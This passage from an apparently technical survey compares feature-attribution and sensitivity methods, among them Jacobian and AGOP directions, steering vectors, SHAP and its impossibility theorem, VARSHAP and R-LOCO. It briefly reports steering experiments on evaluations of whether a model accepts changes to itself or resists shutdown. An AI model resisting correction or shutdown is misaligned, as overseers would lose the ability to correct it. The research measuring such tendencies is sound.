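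2. At every data point, compute the Jacobian from these directions to the next layer's features, and average JᵀJ.
3. Keep the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, and scale each by the square root of its eigenvalue.
4. Repeat for the layer before.

The averaged matrix is the sum of the AGOPs of the next layer's features. "Local" in the method's name refers to neighbouring layers, but the method is a global measure because it averages over a dataset.

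Bushnaq and colleagues compared the new basis with the principal components alone. Their first test used five small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. In the middle layer, 14 principal components across the five models seemed to have no effect on later layers, compared with three directions in the new basis. The new basis also needed fewer interactions to keep 99.9% accuracy across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP in only three.

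The results were clearer for small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Keeping 25 interactions between each pair of layers left accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. One direction in each layer separated animals from vehicles, while principal components spread this distinction over several directions. When the researchers set the value along that direction to the average for the correct group, the network's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the network uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

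The method did not work well on language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, but randomly selected directions had no clear meaning. The principal components were about as interpretable. The new basis needed slightly fewer interactions in some layers. Its advantage was more consistent in TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method in its current form was not suitable for large language models. They suspected that these models represent more features than a layer has dimensions, in which case no set of perpendicular directions could separate them all.

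They also tried Jacobians to the final layer instead of the next one, and report similar results. In one addition model, this version needed 131 interactions across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP, compared with 133 and 82 for the original. But that model has only one transformer block, so the next layer is never far from the final one. They tested the final-layer version on TinyStories-1M, which has eight blocks, but not on GPT-2 small.

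### Searching at a fixed size

The researcher Andrew Mack instead fixed the length of v at R and searched for the direction that makes Δ(v) longest. He followed the gradient of Δ(v)'s length, resetting v to length R after each step. He then repeated the search for directions perpendicular to those already found.

In the example with a and b, the search should choose a when R is below 1.25 and b when R is above 1.25. At R = 2, however, a is still a local maximum, because turning slightly towards b reduces the effect of a without reaching the threshold of b. Only about a third of random starting directions lead to b, so the search needs several starts. It also has to distinguish b from −b, which has no effect at any size. A Jacobian can't make this distinction, because a linear response to −v is always the reverse of the response to v.

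Before relying on this search, Mack tried a local shortcut on one prompt with Qwen-1.8B, a small language model. The shortcut used the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian of the search objective at v = 0. Adding these vectors to the activations had no interesting effect at any size, and a full search seemed necessary to Mack.

This Hessian does not measure the curvature of the later activations. If the objective is the squared length of Δ(v), every term that involves second derivatives of the model vanishes because Δ(0) = 0. This leaves 2JᵀJ, whose eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of the Jacobian J. The report is therefore evidence against Jacobian directions in one case, but it does not show whether the model's second derivatives would help.

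Choosing R is difficult because a small vector barely changes the model's text and a large one makes it incoherent. Mack suggested measuring how varied the texts become as R increases and picking the value at which variety starts to rise sharply. Other suggestions were to train a language model to choose R, or to search at many values of R and inspect all the results.

### Deep causal transcoding

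Mack's later method, deep causal transcoding, finds many directions together by fitting a shallow network to the response of a deep stack of layers, typically ten. The response is the average of Δ over prompts and word positions. The fitted network has the form

Δ(v) ≈ Σ αₖ g(vₖ·v) uₖ

Each vₖ is a direction in the early layer, uₖ is the direction of the resulting change in the later layer, αₖ is the strength of the effect, and g is a fixed function.

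| Version | g(x) | Derivatives it fits | Directions it can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x | First | Perpendicular ones only |
| Quadratic | x² | Second | Ones at other angles, but not their signs |
| Exponential | eˣ − 1 | All orders | Ones at other angles, with signs, but without a proof |

The linear version gives the singular vectors of the Jacobian, which are always perpendicular. Suppose a model responds equally to the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and each produces a separate change in the later layer. The singular vectors then point along the sum and difference of these two directions, so they match neither one. Second derivatives can identify the original directions, because under suitable conditions there is only one way to split these derivatives into contributions from single directions.

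This blending is a problem when a researcher wants to interpret one direction or use it alone to change the model's behaviour. It does not increase distortion, because the sum and difference span the same space as the original pair.

The exponential version starts from approximate singular vectors and improves them in rounds. Each round makes the directions perpendicular to encourage variety, then replaces each one with the gradient of its effect at size R, so the final directions may not be perpendicular. Because the gradients are taken a distance R from the original activations, the method can detect thresholds that derivatives at zero would miss. In the example with a and b, every derivative of the second output is zero at the starting point, but the gradient at b = 2 is not.

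A calibration step makes R large enough for the nonlinear part of the response to matter, because the Jacobian dominates when R is too small. If R is too large, the fit depends on noisy high-order effects. The same calibration setting worked for several models when the later layer was ten layers after the early one.

Mack compared the versions on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat by fitting 512 directions to between 2 and 16 prompts, then measuring how much the best direction shifted the balance between two possible opening words on 100 other prompts. The exponential version scored highest at every number of prompts, and the quadratic version came second. An approximate linear version, which used a random projection of the later activations, did better than the exact Jacobian. Mack's explanation is that forcing the directions to be perpendicular makes them less useful.

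The comparison tested one kind of behaviour and only the best direction from each set, so it does not show which version describes the model's overall response most accurately. The exponential version was not much slower than computing the exact Jacobian. With 512 directions and ten rounds, it takes 5,120 backward passes, compared with 4,096 for the full Jacobian of a layer with 4,096 activations. The quadratic version also needs second derivatives.

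### Power Steering

Later results were more favourable to the Jacobian. Ayyub and Strand compared three ways to find steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*. Their own method, Power Steering, uses the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian between two layers. The second was Mack's original fixed-size search. The third, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), subtracts the average activations for one kind of answer from those for the opposite kind.

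The researchers tested the methods on Qwen3-14B with seven of Anthropic's evaluations of risky tendencies in AI systems. Power Steering closely matched the fixed-size search when they measured the logits of the first word of the answer, but the search did slightly better when another language model judged full answers. Both methods steered more strongly than CAA, and their vectors transferred better from one evaluation to another.

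Power Steering needs roughly 15 forward passes for each pair of layers, whereas the original search could take up to 1,000 optimisation steps. *Power Steering*, the post that introduced the method, reports that finding 12 vectors for every pair of layers in Qwen3-8B took about 30 minutes for one prompt on eight A100 processors.

An earlier experiment in the post compared the methods in more detail, using 120 questions about whether a model would accept changes to itself or resist being shut down. Power Steering and the fixed-size search each found their vectors from a single prompt, using layers 7 and 32, while CAA used 150 prompts. Every method shifted the typical answer in the intended direction but left many answers on the wrong side. At large strengths, the vectors from Power Steering and the search often stopped the model from giving a clear answer, which never happened with CAA.

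The post also describes a test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Given examples such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" with short answers, the model usually copied the format and guessed, but one vector made it work through the steps.

| Task | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Problems like the original | 7.5% | 80.0% |
| Two-digit addition | 0.0% | 71.2% |
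| Three variables | 6.2% | 85.0% |
| Easy word problems | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Hard word problems | 79.0% | 68.0% |

This was the best vector from a search of 378 pairs of layers. It was not the leading vector for its pair, and the leading one did not have the same benefit. Elsewhere in the experiments, lower-ranked vectors sometimes changed the output more than higher-ranked ones. Singular values therefore narrow the search, but researchers still have to add each vector to the model and observe the effect. Mack's result may differ because it covered only the first few eigenvectors on one prompt.

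A steering vector can also have a strong effect even if the model's activations never vary along it in ordinary use. The post checked for this by comparing the activations' component along the vector with their component along random directions. The ratio was 3.7 on arithmetic problems like the original and 0.6 on word problems without mathematics, so the direction seems to be active when the model does arithmetic. This evidence is indirect, since an active direction need not affect the answer.

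### Measuring the size of the output change

All of these methods need a way to compare changes in the output. Adding up squared changes in the later activations treats every activation as equally important, even though the following layers may amplify changes in some and strongly dampen changes in others.

*An exploration of the j lens*, an unfinished 2026 analysis of Gemma-4-31B, shows that this can be misleading. It started from Anthropic's J-lens, which averages the Jacobian from each layer to the final layer over many contexts. Averaging J instead of JᵀJ lets effects of opposite sign cancel, so it favours directions whose effect is consistent across contexts.

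In Gemma, the last step before the logits shrinks some activations about 30 times as much as others. Ranking directions by their effect on the final activations therefore made a few seem overwhelmingly important, but steering with them did very little. Ranking them by their effect on the logits fixed this, but in early layers the top direction slightly changed the logits of a huge number of words, most of which never appeared in the test texts.

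The analysis then weighted changes in the logits by the probability the model gave each word. With this measure, the leading direction at layer 30 changed what kind of author seemed to have written the text. Steering one way produced old-fashioned British stories about people, and the other way produced text about business and growth. The examples are suggestive, but the analysis did not systematically test these interpretations.

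### AGOP directions for detecting concepts

The methods so far find directions first and leave a person to interpret them. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, instead started with a concept, such as whether a text contains a false statement. They used as few as 64 labelled prompts and found a direction for the concept in each layer:

1. Record the layer's activations for each prompt.
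2. Train a nonlinear predictor of the label that relies on the distances between activations.
3. Compute the predictor's AGOP.
4. Redefine distance so that differences along the leading eigenvectors count more, and train the predictor again.
5. After several rounds, keep the leading eigenvectors.

The gradients in step 3 are the predictor's, not the language model's. The eigenvectors therefore show which activations help detect the concept, whether or not the language model uses them in the same way.

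The researchers also combined the directions from all layers in a second predictor. They tested this approach on seven benchmarks for false, harmful, toxic or dishonest text. The next table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on four tests for hallucination (false or invented statements by a model). The last test is to predict which kind of hallucination a question is likely to cause. Each predictor column shows the best version of that type.

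| Test | With AGOP directions | Linear or logistic regression only | Asking the model directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 93.8% | 93.5% | 60.0% |
| HaluEval, general | 84.6% | 84.0% | 76.8% |
| FAVA | 68.4% | 66.1% | 54.3% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2% | 68.6% | 39.9% |

Reading the activations was far more accurate than asking the model, but simpler regression methods also achieved most of this improvement. The AGOP's advantage was at most 2.3 percentage points, and the reported uncertainties on the last two tests were about four to six points.

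Beaglehole and colleagues also steered models by adding a leading eigenvector to the activations in each layer. In one test, they asked two models to repeat a Python program and steered them towards JavaScript. Another language model rated the resulting programs, and the AGOP directions had the best ratings overall. Directions from principal components produced no valid translations. For translation between human languages, however, all the methods had similar ratings.

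### Detection and intervention need different directions

Beaglehole and colleagues point out that it is surprising for a direction found for detection to work for steering at all. Suppose the average activations for two languages differ by 4 along one axis and 1 along another. Within each language, the standard deviation is 4 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second, and the two vary independently. The second axis separates the languages almost perfectly, because their averages differ by ten standard deviations along it. But moving a typical activation from one language to the other requires a change of (4, 1), which is mostly along the first axis.

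Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, tested both uses with ten language models and 15 tasks. To find a direction that represents gender, for example, they might take a sentence where the next word could be "she" or "he". CAA uses the difference between the activations after each word. The gradient version computes the gradients of the loss for "she" and the loss for "he" with respect to the activations before either word appears, then averages the difference between these gradients over many sentences.

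When each answer is a single token (the word or word fragment that a model predicts in one step), this difference is the gradient of the difference between the two answers' logits, because the part shared by the two losses cancels. Unlike the average gradient outer product (AGOP), the method averages the gradients themselves, so gradients that point in opposite directions can cancel. This is less of a problem when every sentence represents the same contrast.

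Activation values were best for detection, while gradients were best for intervention. Adding the averaged activation gradient changed the probability of the target word about twice as much as adding the CAA vector. Editing the model's weights with averaged weight gradients had an even larger effect. The researchers limited the strength of every intervention so that the model's general performance on text stayed at 99% or more of its original score.

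Activation gradients lost most of their advantage when the researchers used all layers together instead of selecting one. The test also suits gradients because it measures the probability of the next word, which is closely related to the quantity being differentiated. It does not measure effects on longer texts.

Part of the difference could also come from where each method reads the activations. CAA requires "she" or "he" to be in the text already, while an intervention has to act before the model produces the word. Drechsel and Herbold tested this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into a large set of rarely active features. Choosing these features from activations before the target word raised their average effect on that word's probability from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below that of the gradient methods. Reading from the earlier position helps but probably does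 not explain the whole difference.

### Directions that affect the training loss

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) computed an AGOP from the language model's own gradients. They differentiated the next-word prediction loss with respect to each layer's activations, using up to eight positions in each of 1,000 texts.

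Concept Energy, a measure based on the AGOP, was used to study when models learn concepts such as parts of speech. For each concept, a linear predictor is trained on the activations, and the share of the total squared gradient that lies along the predictor's directions is measured. If the concept takes up 10 of 1,000 dimensions, 10 random directions would capture 1% on average. A share of 4% is four times as large, which gives a score of log₂ 4 = 2. Concept Energy is this score minus the score of a predictor trained on randomly assigned labels, a subtraction meant to remove effects unrelated to the concept.

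Wang and colleagues followed 12 concepts through the training of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. From step 64 onwards, Concept Energy was positive in 87% of measurements for Pythia-410M and 90% for Pythia-1B. Its first clear peak came before the linear predictor's fastest improvement for 11 of the concepts in Pythia-410M and nine in Pythia-1B.

This order depends heavily on how the event is defined. When defined as the point at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated, the event came before the predictor's improvement for only four concepts in each model, coincided with it for five and came after it for three. About 45% of the layer-by-layer curves had more than one peak, so a single time can be a poor summary of when the loss was sensitive to a concept.

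Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy does not show that a model relies on a concept. A linear predictor may pick up something that only accompanies the concept, and a large gradient describes only the effect of small changes. A researcher could use activation patching to test whether the model uses the directions.

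## When a global ranking misleads about a particular input

Global measures can find effects that local ones miss, such as the effect of temperature on a machine part that fails only in extreme heat or cold. But they average over many inputs, and the average can misstate a feature's importance for every one of them.

### A loan model with two rules

Suppose a loan model scores applicants by income, x₁, if they want a small loan and by savings, x₂, if they want a large one. A third feature, x₃, is the size of the loan, with 0 as the dividing line:

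f = x₁ if x₃ is below 0, and x₂ otherwise

All three features are independent and standard normal, so half the applicants want a small loan.

| Measure | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Squared slope, small loans | 1 | 0 |
| Squared slope, large loans | 0 | 1 |
| Average squared slope, all applicants | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The tie in the last two rows is correct for the applicants as a group, since omitting either feature leaves half the variance unexplained, but it is not correct for any individual applicant. Someone who was refused a small loan and told that savings count as much as income could spend a year saving without improving their chances of approval. The gradient at that applicant's record correctly shows that only income matters.

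The gradient misses the size of the loan, x₃, which also has a total Sobol index of 0.5. An applicant with a low income and high savings would get a better score by asking for a large loan, but the slope for x₃ is zero everywhere except at the dividing line between small and large loans.

### SHAP and its background distribution

SHAP seems to address this problem, because it explains one prediction at a time but also takes large changes into account. Like Shapley effects, it averages over every order in which the features could be revealed. SHAP reveals a feature by fixing it at the applicant's value, and draws the features not yet revealed from a background distribution, usually the training data.

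Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, distinguish conditional SHAP values from the more common marginal ones. The conditional version draws the hidden features from inputs that share the revealed values, while the marginal version draws them without regard to those values. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, call such scores "glocal" because they concern one input but average over a whole distribution.

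An applicant with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 2 who wants a small loan has a score of 0.5. Revealing savings raises the expected score by 1 if they come before loan size in the order, because half the background applicants want large loans. It changes nothing if they come after, so the average change is 0.5.

| Background | Income | Savings | Loan size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.375 | 0.5 | −0.375 |
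| Applicants for small loans | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With the usual background, SHAP ranks savings first, although no change in savings alone would affect this applicant's score. Restricting the background to small loans fixes the ranking, but an analyst would need to know about the two rules to do that. This applicant's SHAP value for savings also depends on the rule for large loans, and would double if the bank doubled the weight on savings in that rule.

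*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) derives a general formula for models that follow different linear rules in different regions. The formula shows that SHAP can credit features the model doesn't use at the input being explained, even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem affects every method with two properties:

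- A method is complete if its scores add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over the background distribution.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score is what it would be if its own function were the whole model.

Marginal SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients. The plain gradient is not complete.

The theorem concerns a user who sees only a feature's score and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". It states that, for any rule the user applies to the score, the rule's lowest chance of being right over all the rising models and its lowest chance over all the falling ones add up to at most 1. A coin flip also achieves a total of 1.

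It assumes that the background distribution includes some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that follow either description inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it, which is true of reasonably large ReLU networks.

The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it further away to give the score any desired value. Suppose the model f has one feature, the background is uniform between −1 and 1, and the input is 0. By completeness, the score is f(0) minus the average of f over the background. Let f(0) be 0, and let the slope of f change only at x = 0.2.

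| Slope below 0.2 | Slope above 0.2 | Score at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.25 | 1 |
| −1 | −7.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 7.25 | −1 |

The first two models have the same score although they behave in opposite ways near the input, while the third has the opposite score to the first despite being identical to it there. The argument extends to many features by linearity, because the proof can use a sum of one-feature functions and bend each one separately.

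A few awkward models are enough to establish a worst-case result, so such a result doesn't show how often a score misleads in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For certain backgrounds, the sign of the score at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

### What a gradient guarantees

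Bilodeau and colleagues also argue that the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. How small the changes must be depends on the model, as with the sine function earlier, so no fixed distance works for all differentiable functions.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it lets the user rule out some pattern of predictions at other inputs that the prediction f(x) alone would allow. They prove that gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is uninformative when the model could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are limited tightly enough, and SHAP becomes informative if the trees are shallow.

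A limit on curvature lets us use the slope to calculate a range of possible outputs. If the slope is 2 and the curvature stays between -1 and 1, increasing the feature by 1 raises the output by between 1.5 and 2.5. The case for local measures therefore depends on knowing something about how smooth the model is, at least over the changes in question.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether real networks behave better than the worst case by training ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image collections. For 20 test inputs per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether the attribution scores could predict two facts: whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

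SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over nearby inputs) sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method did about as well as guessing on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, and the researchers suggest that the tabular models were simpler, which would make slopes a better guide.

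The test of direction penalizes SHAP unnecessarily, because a positive SHAP value means that the feature's current value raises the output above the average, not that a higher value would raise it further. For the model f = x₁, where x₁ is income, an applicant whose income is one unit below average has a SHAP value of −1, although earning more would raise the score. This probably also explains why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its mean, since no input lies below the minimum.

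People do read the scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's overall result. The theorem also applies to users who correct for the distance from the average, because it holds for any rule for interpreting the score.

### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question exactly and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. To find out whether more savings would help an applicant for a small loan, the bank can raise the savings figure and run the model again. It can also change both the savings figure and the loan amount to see whether the answer is different for a larger loan.

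If an analyst knows a limit on the model's slope, they can guarantee a minimum probability that direct queries will detect a change of a given size. Suppose the slope is at most 1, and the analyst wants to detect any change of 0.01 or more in the output as a feature moves across a range of width 0.05. The feature must move at least 0.01 for the output to change by that much, so if such a change occurs, the output differs from its starting value over at least a fifth of the range. Eleven random queries would therefore find a difference with a probability of at least 91%.

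The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough for a 90% chance of detection. Direct querying works best once the analyst has a short list of features to test, so it complements a sensitivity measure more than it replaces one.

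### Selecting features for the whole distribution

The theorem concerns what we can learn from a score about the model near one input. Distortion is an average over all inputs, so the theorem does not show that global measures select the wrong features for a whole distribution. In the example with the bent lines, the steep outer slopes make the SHAP value useless for describing the model near 0. But an explanation of the whole distribution should reflect those slopes, because they are part of what the model does across it.

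The theorem doesn't make SHAP a safe way to choose features for a whole distribution either. Analysts often average the absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a model that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every input that occurs, so this method would discard it.

A smaller example works the same way. Suppose only four inputs occur, equally often: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The model is

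f = x₁(1 − 4x₂²)

At these four inputs the output equals x₁, so x₁ alone gives zero distortion and x₂ alone explains nothing. Yet the marginal SHAP value of x₁ is zero at all four, because SHAP also runs the model at combinations that never occur, such as (1, 1), where the output is −3. The outputs at those combinations exactly cancel the effect of x₁ at the real inputs.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the SHAP values, so that the average includes the artificial combinations. In the example, this raises the average for x₁ from 0 to 0.5. They prove that a feature with a small average after shuffling is safe to discard. The result also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, however inaccurate it is.

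### Replacing the expected output with a local variance

*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) changes SHAP so that distant inputs have little influence. It draws the hidden features from a normal distribution centred on the input being explained, and replaces the expected output with the variance of the output. A feature scores highly if fixing it at its actual value greatly reduces this local variance.

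One argument for using the variance starts from the requirement that adding a constant to every output should not change the scores. The measure can then depend only on how far outputs are from their local average. The other requirements are that zero deviation gives a score of zero, that deviations above and below the average count equally, and that the score for a sum of independent deviations is the sum of their scores. The square is the only continuous function that meets these requirements, up to a constant factor.

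For a linear model with independent perturbations, the size of a feature's VARSHAP score is the feature's squared weight times the variance of its perturbation, which matches the gradient term of the local score. VARSHAP is in effect a Shapley effect for a narrow input distribution, and it needs no derivatives. The impossibility theorem does not apply to VARSHAP because its scores add up to a variance rather than to f(x) minus the average.

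To test VARSHAP, Gajewski and colleagues invented three groups of patients whose response to a treatment followed the same formula, X₁ + 0.2X₂. They then changed the formula for one group and explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of a different group. SHAP's score for X₂ changed from positive to negative, although nothing had changed near that patient. The VARSHAP and LIME scores remained stable. In a second test, LIME attributed importance to a feature that had no effect on the output, while SHAP and VARSHAP correctly scored it near zero.

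They also ranked eight versions of the three methods on handwritten digits, wine quality and Parkinson's disease data. The best versions of VARSHAP had an average rank of 3.39, compared with 3.74 for KernelSHAP with a background drawn from the data. VARSHAP's lead came from tests of how stable and concise the explanations were. KernelSHAP ranked higher on the three main tests of faithfulness, so the results don't show that VARSHAP describes trained models more accurately.

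The scores also depend on the width of the perturbations. For a loan applicant with x₃ = −1, perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.3 almost never trigger the rule for large loans, so savings score close to zero. With a standard deviation of 1, 16% of the perturbed applicants want large loans, and the score for savings rises. Gajewski and colleagues also perturb each feature independently, even when features are correlated. And because a variance has no sign, the scores don't show whether an applicant should raise or lower a feature.

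### Rankings across a tumour growth model

The loan model was designed to make a global ranking fail. Zou and Lewis (2025), in *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations*, looked for similar failures in a model that biologists use. The 2026 journal version, *Using active subspaces to explore discrepancies between global and local parameter sensitivities*, gives the fullest results.

The model describes two types of tumour cell that compete for space. Its six inputs are a growth rate, a maximum volume and a competition strength for each type, and its output is the total tumour volume added up over 56 days. Zou and Lewis divided the range of each input into eight parts, which gives 262,144 regions. They ranked the inputs over the whole space and within each region, using scores from the active subspace, Morris's finite steps and total Sobol indices. They call the rankings within regions local,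 but these rankings come from global measures applied to a small part of the space, not from derivatives at a single point.

Over the whole space, the active subspace ranked the growth rate of the first cell type highest, while the other two methods ranked it fourth. Within the regions, the active subspace produced 304 different rankings of the six inputs. Its ranking for the whole space was correct in only 1,525 regions, or 0.6%. This growth rate came last in five of the ten most common regional rankings.

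Morris's method produced 336 different rankings, and the Sobol indices produced all 720 possible ones. The Sobol count probably includes a lot of noise, since Zou and Lewis used only 25 samples per region. They checked the active subspace for noise by doubling its sample to 50, which reduced the number of rankings only from 304 to 301.

Zou and Lewis next tested whether the differences matter for calibration, which adjusts a model's inputs until its output matches data. In each region, they simulated a tumour, added up to 10% noise to its total volume and adjusted the k highest-ranked inputs to fit the result. The regional ranking gave the better fit 79% of the time when k was 1, and 58% to 64% of the time when k was between 2 and 5. However, each fit had only one number to match, so a close fit does not mean the adjusted inputs were correct. The regional ranking also requires knowing the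 region in advance, and they recommend narrowing the plausible ranges before calibrating.

In the region where every input was at the top of its range, the leading direction for the whole space was almost perpendicular to the directions that mattered there. A surrogate model, which is a fast approximation of a slower one, was as accurate in that region with one regional direction as with four directions from the whole space, and it needed 3 coefficients instead of 15. In a region where the two sets of directions nearly agreed, either kind of surrogate was accurate with a single direction. Zou and Lewis compared only these two regions, which they chose as contrasting cases.

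Mapping every region is practical only for small models. Computing 25 gradients per region by finite differences takes about 46 million runs for the six-input model and would take about 300 billion for a ten-input model.

### Regional explanations

Amoukou and Brunel avoid the grid by letting the data determine the regions. Their method, R-LOCO, builds on LOCO ("leave out covariates"), a global measure that records how much worse predictions get without a feature. It has five steps:

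1. Train one predictor on all the features, and another without each feature in turn.
2. For each data point, list how much the error increases when each feature is missing.
3. Group the data points that have similar lists.
4. Average the lists within each group.
5. To explain a new input, find the group whose members are closest to it and report that group's averages.

With perfect predictors, the increases in squared error for the loan model's three features average 1, 0 and 0.5 among small loans and 0, 1 and 0.5 among large ones. Averaging the two groups gives 0.5 for every feature, the same as the total Sobol indices. The method therefore splits the global score by region without changing what it measures.

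Grouping by the lists works better than grouping by the features themselves, because applicants with similar records can fall under different rules. But different rules can also produce the same lists. For the function that equals x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when it is negative, omitting either feature adds x₂² to the error in both cases, so the method can't tell the two cases apart. Recording the sign of each error as well as its size solves this.

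Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on artificial models whose active features they knew. The simplest model uses x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is at most 0 and x₃ + x₄ otherwise. For each input, they measured the share of a method's top-ranked features that were active. They left out features such as x₆ that only determine which rule applies.

| Method | Linear rules | Nonlinear rules | Rules with interactions |
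|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| LOCO over all inputs | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

The gap between the first two rows shows how much the results depend on finding the right regions. SHAP's 41% is surprisingly low. For the linear rules, an exact calculation gives an active feature three times the SHAP value of an inactive one of the same size, so about 80% of the top two features should be active. The experiment probably exaggerates how badly SHAP does, although 80% would still be well below R-LOCO's 97%.

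Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a group lies entirely within one region, its scores don't depend on the rules in other regions. The proof covers only features that aren't used to define the regions. In the loan model, the score for loan size among small loans does depend on the rule for large ones, and it should, because changing the loan size can switch the rule.

The methods' faithfulness was also tested on two real datasets by setting the highest-ranked features to zero and measuring how much a model's predictions got worse. R-LOCO was the most faithful on diabetes data. On California house prices, it was best for the top three features, but another regional method, FDT, was slightly better beyond that. FDT looks for regions in which several explanation methods agree.

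## Choosing a measure and testing the selection

Local and global measures can both select the wrong features, so an analyst should match the measure to the question and then test the selection separately. The first three steps of this procedure determine what counts as a right answer, so they come before any scores:

1. State the question. Decide whether the explanation covers one prediction or many, and whether it should name important features or rule out unimportant ones.
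2. Fix the output and the input distribution.
3. Set the size of the changes that matter, in the units of each feature.
4. Choose a measure.
5. Select the features or directions, and keep a few rival selections for comparison.
6. Measure the distortion of each selection on fresh inputs.

The choice of output in step 2 can change the ranking. Moving a classifier's logit from 5 to 10 raises the probability only from 0.993 to 0.99995, so a feature that strongly affects the logit may barely affect the probability.

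The input ranges matter just as much. In *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025) applied several global methods to three environmental simulators and found the choice of ranges particularly critical. The methods' rankings generally agreed well. By contrast, Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explanation methods in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5. They recommend checking that two methods use the same output, features and reference inputs, and rerunning each with more computation, before concluding that the methods really disagree.

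### Matching the measure to the question

The budgets in this table are rough guides. N is the number of sampled inputs and d the number of features.

| Question | Access | Features | Budget | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes at one input | Gradients | Any number | 1 gradient, or about 30 with curvature | Gradient and leading Hessian eigenvectors |
| Small changes at one input | Outputs only | Up to hundreds | One run per feature | Finite steps of the chosen size |
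| One prediction compared with a reference input | Gradients | Any number | 10–50 gradients | Integrated gradients, then direct replacement of the top features |
| One prediction, with many features changing | Outputs only | About 100 groups | About 4,000 runs | Total Sobol index over masks |
| Screening over the whole distribution | Gradients | Thousands | Hundreds of gradients or more | Derivative scores or AGOP |
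| Screening over the whole distribution | Outputs only | Tens to hundreds | 10–50 runs per feature | Morris's finite steps |
| Ranking over the whole distribution | Outputs only | Tens | N(d + 2) runs | Total Sobol index |
| Best small set over the whole distribution | Outputs only | Tens | 2N runs per set | Greedy selection by distortion |
| Components of a language model | Gradients | Thousands | Two runs and a backward pass per prompt pair, then one run per shortlisted component | Attribution patching, then activation patching |

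For decision trees and other models with sharp steps, only the rows marked "outputs only" apply, even if software reports a gradient.

According to Scholbeck and colleagues, analysts doing sensitivity analysis commonly screen features with Morris's method or averaged derivatives, then compute Sobol indices for those that remain. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, recommend global screening followed by local analysis of regions of interest, such as failure modes. However, if the screening misses a threshold in the model's response, the later steps will omit the feature that produces it.

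### Testing on fresh inputs

The most direct test is to train a second model to predict the first model's output from the selected features alone, then measure its squared error on records not used for selection or training. On average this error is at least as large as the distortion, because the second model may fit poorly. The resampling estimator avoids that problem but needs realistic values for the omitted features. An analyst who compares many selections on the same test inputs should reserve a separate batch to re-evaluate the best one, since the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low.

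The test should also differ from the method that produced the ranking. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces each feature with its mean and records the change in output. It often scored 0.98 or higher on a faithfulness test with a maximum of 1. Pereira and colleagues attribute this to the test perturbing features in much the same way. The three methods had similar scores on a second test, which removed features cumulatively in order of importance.

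### Signs that a local choice has failed

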